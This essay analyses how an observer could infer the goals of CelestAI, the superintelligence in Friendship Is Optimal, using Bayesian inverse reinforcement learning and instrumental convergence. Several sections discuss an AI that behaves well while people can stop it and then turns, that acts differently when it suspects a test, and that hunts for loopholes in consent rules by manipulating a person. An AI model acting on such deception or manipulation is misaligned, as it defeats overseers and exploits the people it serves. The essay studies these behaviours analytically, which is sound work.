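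The page compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance of being Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue makes it, but probably just bad if RandomBlue does.

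Outcomes are often better evidence of a capable agent's goal than its individual moves. Someone who didn't know the aim of chess might see Deep Blue give up valuable pieces and think it wants to lose them. A much better clue is that game after game ends with the opponent's king trapped. Outcomes can mislead too, because most games also end with fewer pieces on the board. To tell the aim from this side effect, the observer needs games in which Deep Blue traps the king after few captures.

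Lars spends a month miserable as a pony before he asks CelestAI to alter his mind, which suggests that CelestAI's apparent neglect was part of a plan. But an observer can't excuse every act that seems not to fit a candidate utility function this way, because an observer can invent a hidden plan to protect any candidate. If the plan's expected outcome never arrives, the act should count against the candidate.

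### The last man on Earth

One man dies without uploading. Either CelestAI couldn't persuade him or she decided that persuading him wasn't worth the effort. Let q be the chance that another attempt would succeed, v the value to her of success, and c the value to her of what she would give up to make the attempt. She should try if q × v is greater than c. If she didn't try, the observer learns only that q × v was too small, and if she tried and failed, the observer learns little about v.

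The three candidates P, M and F all add up satisfaction, so v could be enormous. Suppose she could give him 100 million years of satisfied life, and the attempt would sacrifice the equivalent of a thousand years of one pony's satisfaction. She should try if the chance of success is above 1 in 100,000. So unless she heavily discounts the future, the sacrifice is a poor explanation for her not trying.

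It becomes a better one if the ponies she creates count as much as humans, as iceman reportedly said. If computing power is scarce, uploading the man uses hardware that could run a new pony, so v is only the difference between his satisfaction and the pony's, which could be zero. But according to TV Tropes, she has enough resources to run the game adequately long before she harvests other galaxies, so she may have had room for both. Much later, when creating more ponies would have been easy, she also persuades the six-limbed aliens to upload. This suggests she has some reason to upload existing people, though she might only want them off a planet she intends to consume.

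The evidence for inability is more direct. In a note on her powers of persuasion, TV Tropes says she could get "almost anyone" to agree, which leaves room for an exception. She may also have known less about this man than about her players. She has complete knowledge of uploaded minds, but if someone refuses to upload, she can study him only from the outside. But her standard of consent requires only that a person say the right words, so it is surprising that she never got him to say them. A fuller account might show whether she could even reach him.

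Inability is therefore the better explanation, but only moderately, because it relies on the contributors' description of her failure. We can infer more from the timing of what followed, since she started to consume the planet shortly after his death. If she waited because of him, she went without Earth's matter for the sake of a man who had refused her, so he was still more than raw material to her.

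### Lars after uploading

Lars keeps spending his time on drink and sex. This may be what he wants, or CelestAI may be unable to offer him more, or she may not care whether his life improves. The observer can test these explanations by looking at how she treats other people.

David has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values doing so, which shows that CelestAI can provide a life with challenges. She can also increase people's intelligence and alter their minds if they agree. Lack of ability is therefore a poor explanation for Lars's life. So is lack of knowledge, since she understands his uploaded mind completely. She may alter people's minds only if they want it at a fundamental level, and that rule could still limit her. But she got Lars to want one change within a month, so she could probably have led him to want others.

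Complete indifference doesn't fit well either. She gives Lars a private part of the game world where mares outnumber stallions by almost a hundred to one, compared with about twenty to one in David's, so she evidently pays attention to what each of them enjoys. She might still be indifferent to Lars's development, as distinct from his enjoyment, as F would predict.

The best explanation is that his life matches his wishes as she understands them. Before uploading, he cared about money and status, but he also complained that his money was no good if he couldn't spend it on making himself happy. If he wanted money mainly for the pleasure it could buy, his new life also fulfils the wishes he had when she first dealt with him. Those are the wishes P uses, so all three candidates predict his new life.

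A further difficulty is that CelestAI has influenced the wishes she is satisfying. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour changes after someone manipulates them. One pair that fits the behaviour describes a rational person with new goals. Another describes a person whose goals haven't changed but whose behaviour no longer serves those goals. Both pairs predict everything the person does, so an observer who watched Lars for a million years couldn't tell from his behaviour which one describes him.

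The observer can still look for evidence of which definition of Lars's wishes CelestAI uses, such as an episode in which he began to want something more difficult, like learning magic, and she had to decide whether to help him or talk him out of it. An agent that served his present wishes as they changed, without steering them, would help him, while an agent with goal M would have a reason to talk him out of it, because drink is easier to provide.

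## Telling ends from means, rules and display

CelestAI's most dramatic acts reveal little about what she wants. She destroys rival AIs, turns planets into computers and sends probes to other galaxies, but a superintelligence with a completely different goal would probably do the same. The way she gets one man to agree to upload is better evidence, because agents with different goals would have treated him differently.

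### Acts that almost any goal would explain

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips also benefits from extra matter and from staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's terminal goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Many agents would also have reason to remove anything that threatened them.

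Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any terminal goal. If both ideas are right, an observer can't infer CelestAI's goal from her intelligence, and can infer very little about it from her pursuit of power.

An act is evidence for one goal over another only if it was more likely under that goal. Suppose an agent that satisfies human values would destroy a dangerous rival with probability 0.98, and a paperclip maker would do so with probability 0.97. Learning that CelestAI destroyed a rival then multiplies the odds that she satisfies human values rather than makes paperclips by only 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01.

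How she deals with threats is more informative. When programmers could build another AI, she persuades them to upload, although a paperclip maker with her abilities might find it quicker to kill them. This counts against the paperclip hypothesis, but P, M and F all predict it, because each programmer who uploads becomes another person for her to satisfy.

Her conversion of planets is also weak evidence. Bostrom points out that an agent able to build self-copying probes could gradually colonise much of the observable universe after one successful launch, so extra resources would be worth acquiring even if they were of little use. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant galaxies to defend that planet or to calculate better plans for it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

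The last example weakens the earlier evidence against a satisfaction threshold, because an agent with such a threshold could use more matter to make sure nobody ever fell below it.

The observer can learn more from what the superintelligence spares. She asks the six-limbed aliens to upload but uses other intelligent species as raw material, whereas a paperclip maker would have used them all. An agent that doesn't expand at all may still have an unlimited goal. Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile if the agent lacks efficient technology or if competitors have already taken everything within reach.

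### Tests for a terminal goal

If the vegetable robot fills its tank only for the sake of the tomatoes, it will empty the tank to save them in a drought and stop filling it after the last harvest. If it values a full tank for its own sake, it may let the tomatoes die. An observer can look for similar moments in CelestAI's history, when an apparent means no longer served the apparent end.

An agent's ends can be easier to tell from its means when it has more resources than its earlier plans required. By the end of *Friendship Is Optimal*, according to TV Tropes, CelestAI has so much computing power that she can run her ponies' worlds many times faster than real time. An agent that valued computing power for its own sake would have no reason to spend it this way. CelestAI uses it to give her ponies more days of life in each year outside the game, which suggests that those days are closer to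 what she wants than the computing power is.

A conflict between two goods can show which one is the means. CelestAI rarely lies outright, even to people who don't work for Hofvarpnir, because a lie could make her seem untrustworthy. She prefers to leave things out or choose misleading words. Her honesty towards these people therefore looks like a way to keep their trust. A good test would be a case, like Ruth's invented comets, in which a lie would satisfy somebody better and nobody could ever discover it. If CelestAI told the truth even then, she might value honesty for its own sake.

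Her friendliness is harder to classify. TV Tropes suggests that she is nice to people only because she needs their cooperation, but she insists that a friendship can have a purpose and still be real. She needs much less from people once they have uploaded, so how she treats them afterwards is better evidence than how she charmed them before.

Omissions are informative when the act would have taken few resources. CelestAI keeps a copy of all human art but kills every animal on Earth. She could have uploaded the animals and still used the planet for matter. If running a dog takes a fifth of the computing power she needs for a fully satisfied pony, and she leaves out the dog to make room for the pony, she values a day of the dog's life at less than 0.2 of a day of the pony's. If a hamster takes a thousandth of the power, leaving it out means she values its day at less than 0.001 of the pony's.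 These limits hold however many resources she has, as long as she has a use for all her computers. The art shows less about her values, because her players enjoy it and she would have kept it for them even if she put no value on art herself.

Observers can also tell an end from a means by seeing what a machine does when a new shortcut becomes available. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a machine with an internal memory unit that measures its progress towards some goal X. The machine discovers that it can change the number in the unit directly and stops pursuing X. They conclude that its goal had always been a high number, and that observers had mistaken X, a means of raising the number, for the goal itself.

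CelestAI gains a similar shortcut when people upload, since she can then change their minds directly. But David still has to learn magic from scratch. If she cared only about felt satisfaction, she could have offered him the pleasure of mastering magic without the work. This counts against F, but only slightly, because he might have refused.

### Would she mass-produce contented ponies?

Suppose Ruth needs 100 units of computing power and is satisfied to a level of 0.9, while a simple pony that wants only to lie in the sun with a friend needs one unit and is satisfied to a level of 1. With 100 units, CelestAI could run either Ruth, for a total satisfaction of 0.9, or 100 simple ponies, for a total of 100. P, M and F are all totals, so under each candidate, CelestAI would use most of the universe to run simple ponies if they meet Hanna's definition of "human".

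*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives some support to the assumption behind this example. It argues that digital minds could benefit far more than people from each unit of resources, and that their numbers are only one of several possible reasons. It links this possibility to the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from resources that anyone trying to maximise total welfare would have to give it everything.

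In the story, though, CelestAI seems to create new minds as a means of satisfying former humans. According to TV Tropes, she designs the inhabitants of each private world for the benefit of the former human who lives there. The Eldraeverse forum post criticises her for creating minds as instruments for satisfying other minds without first checking whether those other minds' values are sane or ethical. An agent that mass-produced contented ponies wouldn't need a former human in every world, and it would have a better use for spare computing power than running the existing worlds faster.

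This evidence counts against all three candidates as they stand. One repair would be to leave created ponies out of the total, but that contradicts iceman's reported remark that CelestAI values them as much as humans. A more promising repair is to suppose that Hanna's definition requires a mind as complex as a person's. A created pony would then take about as much computing power as Ruth, and the total maximiser would get only slightly more by choosing the pony (1 instead of 0.9). Even with that small difference, CelestAI should go on creating ponies long after her uploaded humans have all the companions they want.

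She may be doing this without the story showing it, since the story follows people who used to be human, and a world without any of them would have no obvious place in the plot. Or iceman may never have worked out this consequence of the goal. The lack of mass-produced ponies in the story is therefore moderate evidence against a simple total, and it doesn't help us choose among P, M and F.

### Obeying a rule and valuing what it protects

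When a rule blocks an agent's favourite plans, its best remaining plan is often at the edge of what the rule allows. If the vegetable robot is only obeying a rule to stay off the neighbour's plot, it will plant right up to the fence, whereas a robot that cared about the neighbour's lettuces would leave a gap so that its tomatoes didn't shade them.

Hanna's rule forbids CelestAI from uploading people without their consent. An agent that valued consent would want people to understand the decision and make it freely, whereas one that only obeyed the rule would look for the easiest way to get whatever the rule counts as consent.

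CelestAI makes Lars come to one of her upload centres, gets him drunk and then presses him until he agrees. Suppose she has one attempt, and the probability that he agrees is 0.3 if she explains everything while he is sober and 0.9 if he is drunk. Let an upload with real consent be worth 100 to her and an upload with drunken consent be worth x. Asking him sober then has an expected value of 30, and getting him drunk has an expected value of 0.9x. If she chooses to get him drunk, x must be at least about 33. For an agent that only obeys the consent rule, x would be 100. The episode therefore rules out an agent that cares a great deal about real consent, but not one that cares a little.

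The table compares three kinds of agent across several episodes.

| Episode | Ignores consent | Obeys a rule about consent | Values real consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't upload the last man by force | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| She gets Lars drunk so that he will agree to upload | Unlikely, because she wouldn't need his agreement | Likely | Unlikely |
| She lets Lars suffer for a month until he asks her to alter his mind | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely, because she engineered the request |

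All three episodes are likely only if she is obeying a rule. Her treatment of Lars also fits this explanation. She accepts his drunken yes to the irreversible destruction of his body, but she won't make him enjoy being a pony until he asks. If she valued his consent for the reasons people usually do, she would take more care over the bigger decision. Her behaviour makes more sense if she is meeting two separate requirements, each with its own wording.

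Another possibility is that she values consent exactly as Hanna's program defines it, so Lars's drunken words would count as real consent to her. We might be able to distinguish this value from a rule about her own conduct by how she responds when somebody else breaks the rule. If a player threatened his brother to make him say the right words, an agent that valued programmed consent might try to prevent the threat, at least if the program's definition excluded threats, while an agent that only had a rule about its own conduct would have no reason to interfere and might welcome the extra upload.

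CelestAI's explanation of coercion also suggests that she is looking for how much a rule against it lets her do. She tells Lars that she isn't coercing people if she puts them in situations where their own choices make them more likely to upload. Suppose Lars rates his life on Earth at 6 and life as a pony at 4, so he stays. CelestAI then persuades so many other people to upload that shops close, his money becomes worthless and his life on Earth falls to 3, so he chooses to upload. Nobody has threatened him, but CelestAI has caused him to go from a life he rated at 6 to one he rates at 4.

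A rule against coercion that covers only threats and force would allow this. An agent that valued people's freedom from pressure would also ask who had made the alternative worse. The trip to the centre and the beer are stronger evidence that CelestAI was looking for a loophole than the decay of society is, because she aimed them at Lars. The decay is weak evidence because she would have uploaded the other people even if he had never existed.

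Her words are also some evidence. If Lars counts as a Hofvarpnir employee, she has to believe what she tells him, so she thinks her methods fall outside the programmed definition. That would show how she interprets the rule, but not whether she would still follow it if Hanna removed it. An agent that valued what the rule protects would behave much the same without the rule.

### Good behaviour while people can intervene

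An agent may also behave well because people are watching and could shut it down. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to produce digits of pi, and which cooperates with humans because that is currently the best way to produce them. If circumstances changed so that destroying humanity would produce more digits, it would do so at once, without any change in its goal.

Suppose an agent has either goal B, which is to help people, or goal H, which conflicts with their welfare. While people can still stop the agent, it cooperates on any one occasion with probability 0.99 under B and 0.97 under H. The probability is slightly lower under H because the agent might make a mistake or see a chance to escape.

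One cooperative act multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. If B and H were equally likely to begin with, 100 independent cooperative acts raise the odds to 7.7 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent for B.

But an agent with goal H may decide once to behave well until it is safe. If all 100 acts follow from that decision, they provide no more evidence than a single act. The odds of B remain 1.02 to 1, a probability of about 51 per cent. If the agent reconsiders ten times and performs ten acts after each decision, the odds are 1.02 to the tenth power, or about 1.2 to 1.

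It is usually more realistic to assume that a superintelligence's good behaviour comes from a single decision than from many independent ones. A superintelligence has the same reason to cooperate every time, can plan far ahead, and seldom makes the careless mistakes that would make each act separate evidence about its goals. An observer therefore shouldn't treat a long record of good behaviour as strong evidence merely because it is long.

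The agent's behaviour reveals more about its goal once it no longer fears intervention. Suppose it then continues to treat people well with probability 0.95 if its goal is B, but only 0.05 if its goal is H. Continued good treatment favours B by 19 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than 100 cooperative acts under supervision, even if those acts were independent.

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, iceman doubted that trained systems would have a hidden goal like H. Developers normally train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. Iceman argued that these adjustments reach the whole network, and saw no reason for them to produce an inner agent with goals different from the training objective. If he is right, the observer should start by treating such a hidden goal as unlikely. The score alone can't rule one out,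 though, because two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same score.

### Evidence from secure control

In the 2014 LessWrong discussion about Lars, the participant who defended leaving him as he was made a similar point about power. On Earth, CelestAI might break ordinary moral rules because uploading everyone matters most. Once she has complete control, however, she "has no excuses left", and whatever she does to people is her choice.

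The critic in the same discussion doubted that her choices would be easy to judge even then. The most responsible act for a superintelligence might sometimes look like abuse if a person did it. An observer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking which goal predicts her conduct before judging whether it is good.

The observer also has to decide when CelestAI became secure. Bukal, a LessWrong reader commenting on a draft of the story, assumed that she would have made herself invincible against human technology before starting any plan that might antagonise people. If so, she had no need to fear a shutdown by the time she got Lars drunk. But she still needed people to agree to upload, which gave her a reason to charm and deceive them. Her conduct reveals most about her utility function after a person has uploaded, because she then has little reason to fear a shutdown or to seek that person's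 agreement to upload.

After the last human dies, nobody on Earth can stop CelestAI, and her uploaded players occupy hardware that she could use for something else. An agent that had only pretended to care about them to gain power would probably delete them. CelestAI runs their worlds for hundreds of millions of years, which is strong evidence against a hidden goal unrelated to her players. It doesn't distinguish between P, M and F, because she has a reason to keep the players under each of them.

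Even an agent with no rivals on Earth may not believe it is secure, and that belief is what matters to the observer. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. It could then keep behaving well to impress whoever was watching, just as a real AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

Waiting to see how a real agent behaves once its control is secure could be disastrous. Bukal wrote that by the time people notice a superintelligence doing something they want to stop, they probably can't stop it. The odds of 19 to 1 would be useful to a historian, but they would come too late for the people deciding whether to trust the agent.

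Observers could give the agent a small amount of unsupervised power and see what it did. A patient agent with goal H would often ignore this opportunity and wait for a better one. If it took the opportunity only one time in five, and an agent with goal B cooperated 99 per cent of the time, good behaviour would favour B over H by 0.99 to 0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. That is stronger evidence than one act under supervision, but too weak to justify giving the agent control of a planet.

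### Agents that change their own goals

An agent that wants people's trust could change its utility function so that it really does care about them, rather than pretending to, and let them inspect the result. Miller and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent might choose to do this even though it would normally want to keep its terminal goals.

In a game that illustrates the argument, an AI promises a woman named Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose the AI gains 10 if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once she has been nice, the AI would rather keep all 10 than give the reward and be left with 7. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets nothing.

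Now suppose the AI adds a penalty of 5 to its utility function for breaking a promise. Breaking the promise would then be worth 10 − 5 = 5, and keeping it would be worth 7, so the AI will pay. If Alice can see the change, she will be nice. The AI then gets 7 instead of 0 by its original utility function, so it had a good reason to change.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. The agent has to expect a better result by the standard of its old utility function, it has to care how others treat it, and they have to be able to observe its utility function at least partly. In a short story at the start of the paper, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off. A promise to look after them wouldn't be credible, so it gives their desires half the weight in its utility function.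 Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and rewrites its code to make its goals easier for people to understand. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it has the power to do so.

This possibility changes how an observer should interpret good behaviour. Suppose that 30 per cent of agents that began with goal H have changed to B by the time they are secure. The probability that an agent that began with H treats people well is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. Good treatment therefore gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that the agent began with B. The odds that it has goal B now are much higher, because they also count the agents that changed from H to B. The observer therefore has to say whether a candidate describes the agent's original goal or its present one.

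Competition could also make present goals hard to tell apart. Miller and colleagues imagine thousands of equally powerful AIs fighting for limited resources. Each gains a small advantage by replacing part of its original goal with one that makes others treat it better, and the survivors end up with almost the same utility function.

CelestAI has little reason to revise her utility function to please others. She removes her rivals, and Miller and colleagues expect an agent that rapidly becomes the most powerful one around to keep its utility function unchanged. Her players can't inspect her code, so changing it wouldn't win their trust. She also keeps some features of her goal that such a revision would probably have removed, such as the requirement that everyone become a pony.

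Bostrom also suggests that an agent might edit its goals to remove a part it will almost never use, because storing that part could take more resources than it is worth. Once the last human on Earth was dead, CelestAI might have thought she would never again need the rule about asking before an upload. She still asks the six-limbed aliens, so she either kept the rule or had some other reason to want their agreement.

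## Scoring the candidates against the record

Some of CelestAI's acts favour P, which counts the wishes people had when she first dealt with them. Others favour M, which counts their wishes after any changes they agreed to, and a few are evidence against F, which counts only felt satisfaction. An observer can weigh these acts together using Bayes' rule.

The observer first gives each candidate a prior, its probability without considering the acts. For each act, the observer then estimates the likelihood, the probability of that act if the candidate were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods gives the candidate's weight. Dividing that weight by the sum of all the candidates' weights gives the posterior, the candidate's probability given the acts.

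### From utilities to likelihoods

A utility function ranks an agent's options but doesn't say how likely the agent is to choose each one. A common assumption is that better acts are exponentially more likely:

Pr(a | U) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Pr is probability, U is the candidate utility function, and Q(a) is the expected utility of act a if the agent continues to choose well afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the observer calculates exp(βQ) for every available act and divides each result by the sum of all the results. β measures how reliably the agent chooses better acts.

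Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to infer reward functions. Their method assigns a probability to each possible reward function and doesn't require the agent to be infallible. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind stopped learning shortly before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's original algorithm.

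The effect of β is easiest to see in the example of Ruth, the uploaded astronomer. The table shows the probability, calculated from the scores in that example, that CelestAI sends her real observations instead of making her a baker or inventing comets.

| β | If her goal is P | If her goal is M | If her goal is F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
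| 50 | 1.00 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random and its acts carry no information about its goal. As β grows, the probability that it picks the best act approaches 1, so a single choice can almost rule out a candidate. If CelestAI sends the observations, the odds of P against M rise by a factor of about 2.6 when β is 5, and about 149 when it is 50. An agent with a negative β would prefer its worst options, so assuming a positive β excludes the perfect minimiser that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

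Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the action probabilities, because the constant cancels when the observer divides by the sum. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so the observer must put the candidates on comparable scales before using one β for all of them. P, M and F all run from 0 to 1 per person per day by convention. If F ran from 0 to 2, the same β would describe a more reliable agent.

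A superintelligence should have a very high β, so its choices should involve little chance. Likelihoods can still be far from 0 and 1 because the observer doesn't know exactly which options CelestAI had or what each would have achieved. A likelihood of 0.6 means that an agent with that goal would do the act in about six out of ten of the situations that fit the observer's information.

### How people infer goals from movement

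People seem to make similar calculations without writing them down. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told them the dot was an intelligent alien and asked them to judge its goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an alien moving through mazes with three marked places, A, B and C. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes, a solid wall forced the alien to go around whether it was heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the alien went around anyway, people took the unused shortcut as evidence and rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

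In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal and then rated two routes it might take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three Bayesian models and a simple rule that looked only at the latest movement. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

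| Model of the alien | Judging its present goal | Judging its earlier goal | Predicting its next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have to visit somewhere first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model because most of the paths fitted every model. The models differed mainly when the alien's latest step was ambiguous but its earlier route was not. Similarly, most of CelestAI's acts don't distinguish P from M, so a candidate may explain many of them and still have passed very few real tests.

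The third experiment tested when people infer that someone intends to stop somewhere on the way. A slightly crooked walk home may mean nothing, but someone who goes far out of their way to pass the same shop from several different starting points probably means to go there. The participants' predictions followed this pattern. The changing-goal model did worse because it treated each detour as a change of mind, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

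A missing candidate can make an agent look incompetent. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's answers best with β at 0.5, while the changing-goal model did so with β at 2, because the fixed-goal model could explain detours only as mistakes. If CelestAI seems to blunder often, the list of candidates is probably incomplete.

These results show that people watching a simple agent in a maze make judgements that resemble Bayesian inference, but not that people can judge a superintelligence correctly. The participants knew that the alien was pursuing a goal, and in the first two experiments they could see the three likely goals. The models also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze.

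### Four acts and three candidates

The example below gives P, M and F a prior of one third each. The acts come from the summary on TV Tropes, but the observer has to choose the likelihoods because the story doesn't supply them. Each likelihood therefore needs a reason that another reader can dispute.

| Act | P | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| She converts matter to computers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She arranges a bad month so that Lars asks her to alter him | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
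| She lets David learn magic from scratch | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| She lets some people die at their own request | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Product of the likelihoods | 0.0432 | 0.1296 | 0.0081 |
| Posterior | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

**Converting matter.** All three candidates get 0.9 because more computers would help CelestAI under each of them, so this act doesn't change the posteriors. The number is below 1 because she might have had a better use for some of the matter.

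**Lars's month.** When Lars first dealt with CelestAI, he mocked the ponies as too girly and would have refused the alteration if she had offered it then. An agent that served his wishes from that time would probably not make him miserable to change them, so P gets 0.1. Under M and F, the plan soon gains more than it loses. Suppose his pony life would otherwise score 0.5 a day, the bad month scores 0.2 a day and life after the alteration scores 0.9 a day. The month loses 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, and the alteration then gains 0.4 points a day, making up the loss in 23 days. M and F get only 0.6 because CelestAI might have found a quicker way to persuade him.

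On David's magic, P gets 0.8 because he probably wanted to start from scratch. M gets 0.6 because it counts the same wish but also gives CelestAI a reason to steer him towards something easier. F gets 0.3 because she could have offered him the pleasure of mastery without the work, though he might have refused this or enjoyed the learning itself. The contributors to TV Tropes seem to infer David's wish from the fact that she let him learn from scratch, which would make the argument circular. But there is some separate evidence that he enjoys working things out, because he also solves a magic puzzle and has an epiphany that earns him a large award.

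**Deaths by request.** Under P, a person's original wishes still count after death, so a wish to die at a time of one's own choosing can still be fulfilled. P gets only 0.6 because many people may not have had that wish when they arrived. Under M, a wish to die counts while the person has it, but a dead person has no wishes left to fulfil, so CelestAI would often do better to persuade the person to accept a change. M therefore gets 0.4. F gets 0.05 because the dead feel no satisfaction and CelestAI could offer to remove the boredom or distress behind the request.

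M is therefore three times as likely as P and 16 times as likely as F. These ratios are only as reliable as the numbers in the table.

### What Lars already wanted

P's likelihood of 0.1 for the bad month assumes that Lars began to want the alteration only after he uploaded. But CelestAI can alter people only if they want it "at their fundamental level" and agree in speech or writing. Lars may have met the first condition before he uploaded. If he wanted enjoyment for its own sake and had no deep attachment to his human tastes, the alteration would serve his original wishes. CelestAI would then have used the bad month to get him to ask for something he already wanted.

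On this reading, P's likelihood rises to 0.4. It should still be lower than M's, because the month made him unhappy and an agent with goal P would have more reason to spare him that. P's product becomes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1728. The posteriors are now 0.56 for P, 0.42 for M and 0.03 for F (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding), so P now ranks above M, reversing their earlier order.

P and M score equally when P's likelihood for this act is 0.3. P's likelihoods for David's magic and the deaths are already too high to triple, so reversing the ranking through either of those would require lowering M's likelihood, to below 0.2 for the magic or about 0.13 for the deaths. M's likelihood for the deaths is the more doubtful of the two, since an agent with goal M could probably talk most people out of dying. But no other number depends as directly on one disputed fact as P's likelihood for the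 treatment of Lars, so whether CelestAI looks more like P or M depends mainly on what Lars wanted before she made him miserable.

This difficulty arises whenever an agent's goal concerns somebody else's wishes. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another. If the second agent is trying to open a box and an observer thinks it wants the box shut, the observer will mistake help for hindrance. To judge what CelestAI was doing to Lars, we have to infer his goal as well as hers.

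If Lars were real and the two readings were equally likely, the observer could average P's likelihoods to get 0.25. The posteriors would then be 0.53 for M and 0.44 for P. But if iceman's text doesn't establish what Lars wanted, there is no hidden fact to average over, and the observer should report both sets of posteriors.

The observer may also doubt that CelestAI arranged the month, since Lars concludes that she did from the stare she gives in answer to his question. Suppose the scene had probability 0.9 if she arranged the month, and 0.2 if she didn't and Lars misread her. With the original likelihoods, the probability of the scene is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 under P, and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 under M and F. The posteriors become 0.45 for P, 0.52 for M and 0.03 for F. Less reliable evidence brings the candidates closer together, and lower reliability grades in the record should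 have the same effect.

### Where the priors come from

Equal priors are a convenient starting point, but an observer may have reasons to think some goals more likely than others before considering the acts. Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. A prior that favours rewards near zero is better if most situations probably matter very little to the agent. For adventure games, they used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

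Simplicity is another possible reason to give the candidates different priors. One common rule halves a candidate's prior for each extra bit a program needs to express it. A difference of ten bits would make one candidate 1,024 times less likely than another before considering the evidence, which would overwhelm the evidence in the table. Nobody knows how long Hanna's definitions of a wish, an agreed change or a feeling would be, so small differences between the written formulas don't justify such large differences in the priors.

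Hanna's intentions are more useful. According to TV Tropes, she wanted an AI that satisfied customers, and CelestAI was only meant to make players happy. This gives some support to F. But Hanna also required people's consent before CelestAI altered their minds, which suggests that she cared about more than their feelings. If an observer gives F a prior of 0.5 and P and M 0.25 each, the original likelihoods lead to posteriors of 0.23 for P, 0.69 for M and 0.09 for F. F's prior would have to be 16 times M's for the two to have equal posteriors.

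If the observer uses Hanna's statement of the goal to set the priors, they shouldn't also enter it in the table as an act that confirms those priors, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### Acts that belong to one plan

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the acts are independent given the goal. Ramachandran and Amir justified this by assuming that the agent follows a stationary policy, meaning that its choice in a situation doesn't depend on the date or on its earlier acts. CelestAI often carries out plans with several steps, so the independence assumption may fail if each step gets its own entry.

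Suppose an observer divides Lars's story into three acts: CelestAI makes the month unpleasant, lets him learn that an alteration is possible, and waits for him to ask. Giving each act a likelihood of 0.1 under P and 0.6 under M would favour M by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1. But once she has arranged the month for this purpose, the other two acts are almost certain under either goal. If each has a likelihood of 0.95 under both, the whole episode favours M by 6 to 1, as it did when it was a single entry. Treating the three acts as independent is the same mistake as counting 100 cooperative acts separately when they all follow from one decision to behave well.

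The observer should therefore estimate each act's likelihood given both the candidate and the earlier acts, or score the whole plan at once. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a single overall probability distribution instead of scaling the probabilities separately at each step. The deaths also belong in one entry if they result from one policy about such requests, however many people die.

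### Goals that nobody listed

The posteriors add up to 1 only because the calculation assumes that P, M or F is correct. An observer can relax this assumption by adding a catch-all candidate for every unlisted goal. Its likelihoods are hard to estimate because it makes no definite predictions.

Suppose the catch-all gets the same prior as the others and a likelihood of 0.5 for each act. Its product is 0.0625, and the posteriors become 0.18 for P, 0.53 for M, 0.03 for F and 0.26 for the catch-all. M is still three times as likely as P, but it is now only slightly more likely than not.

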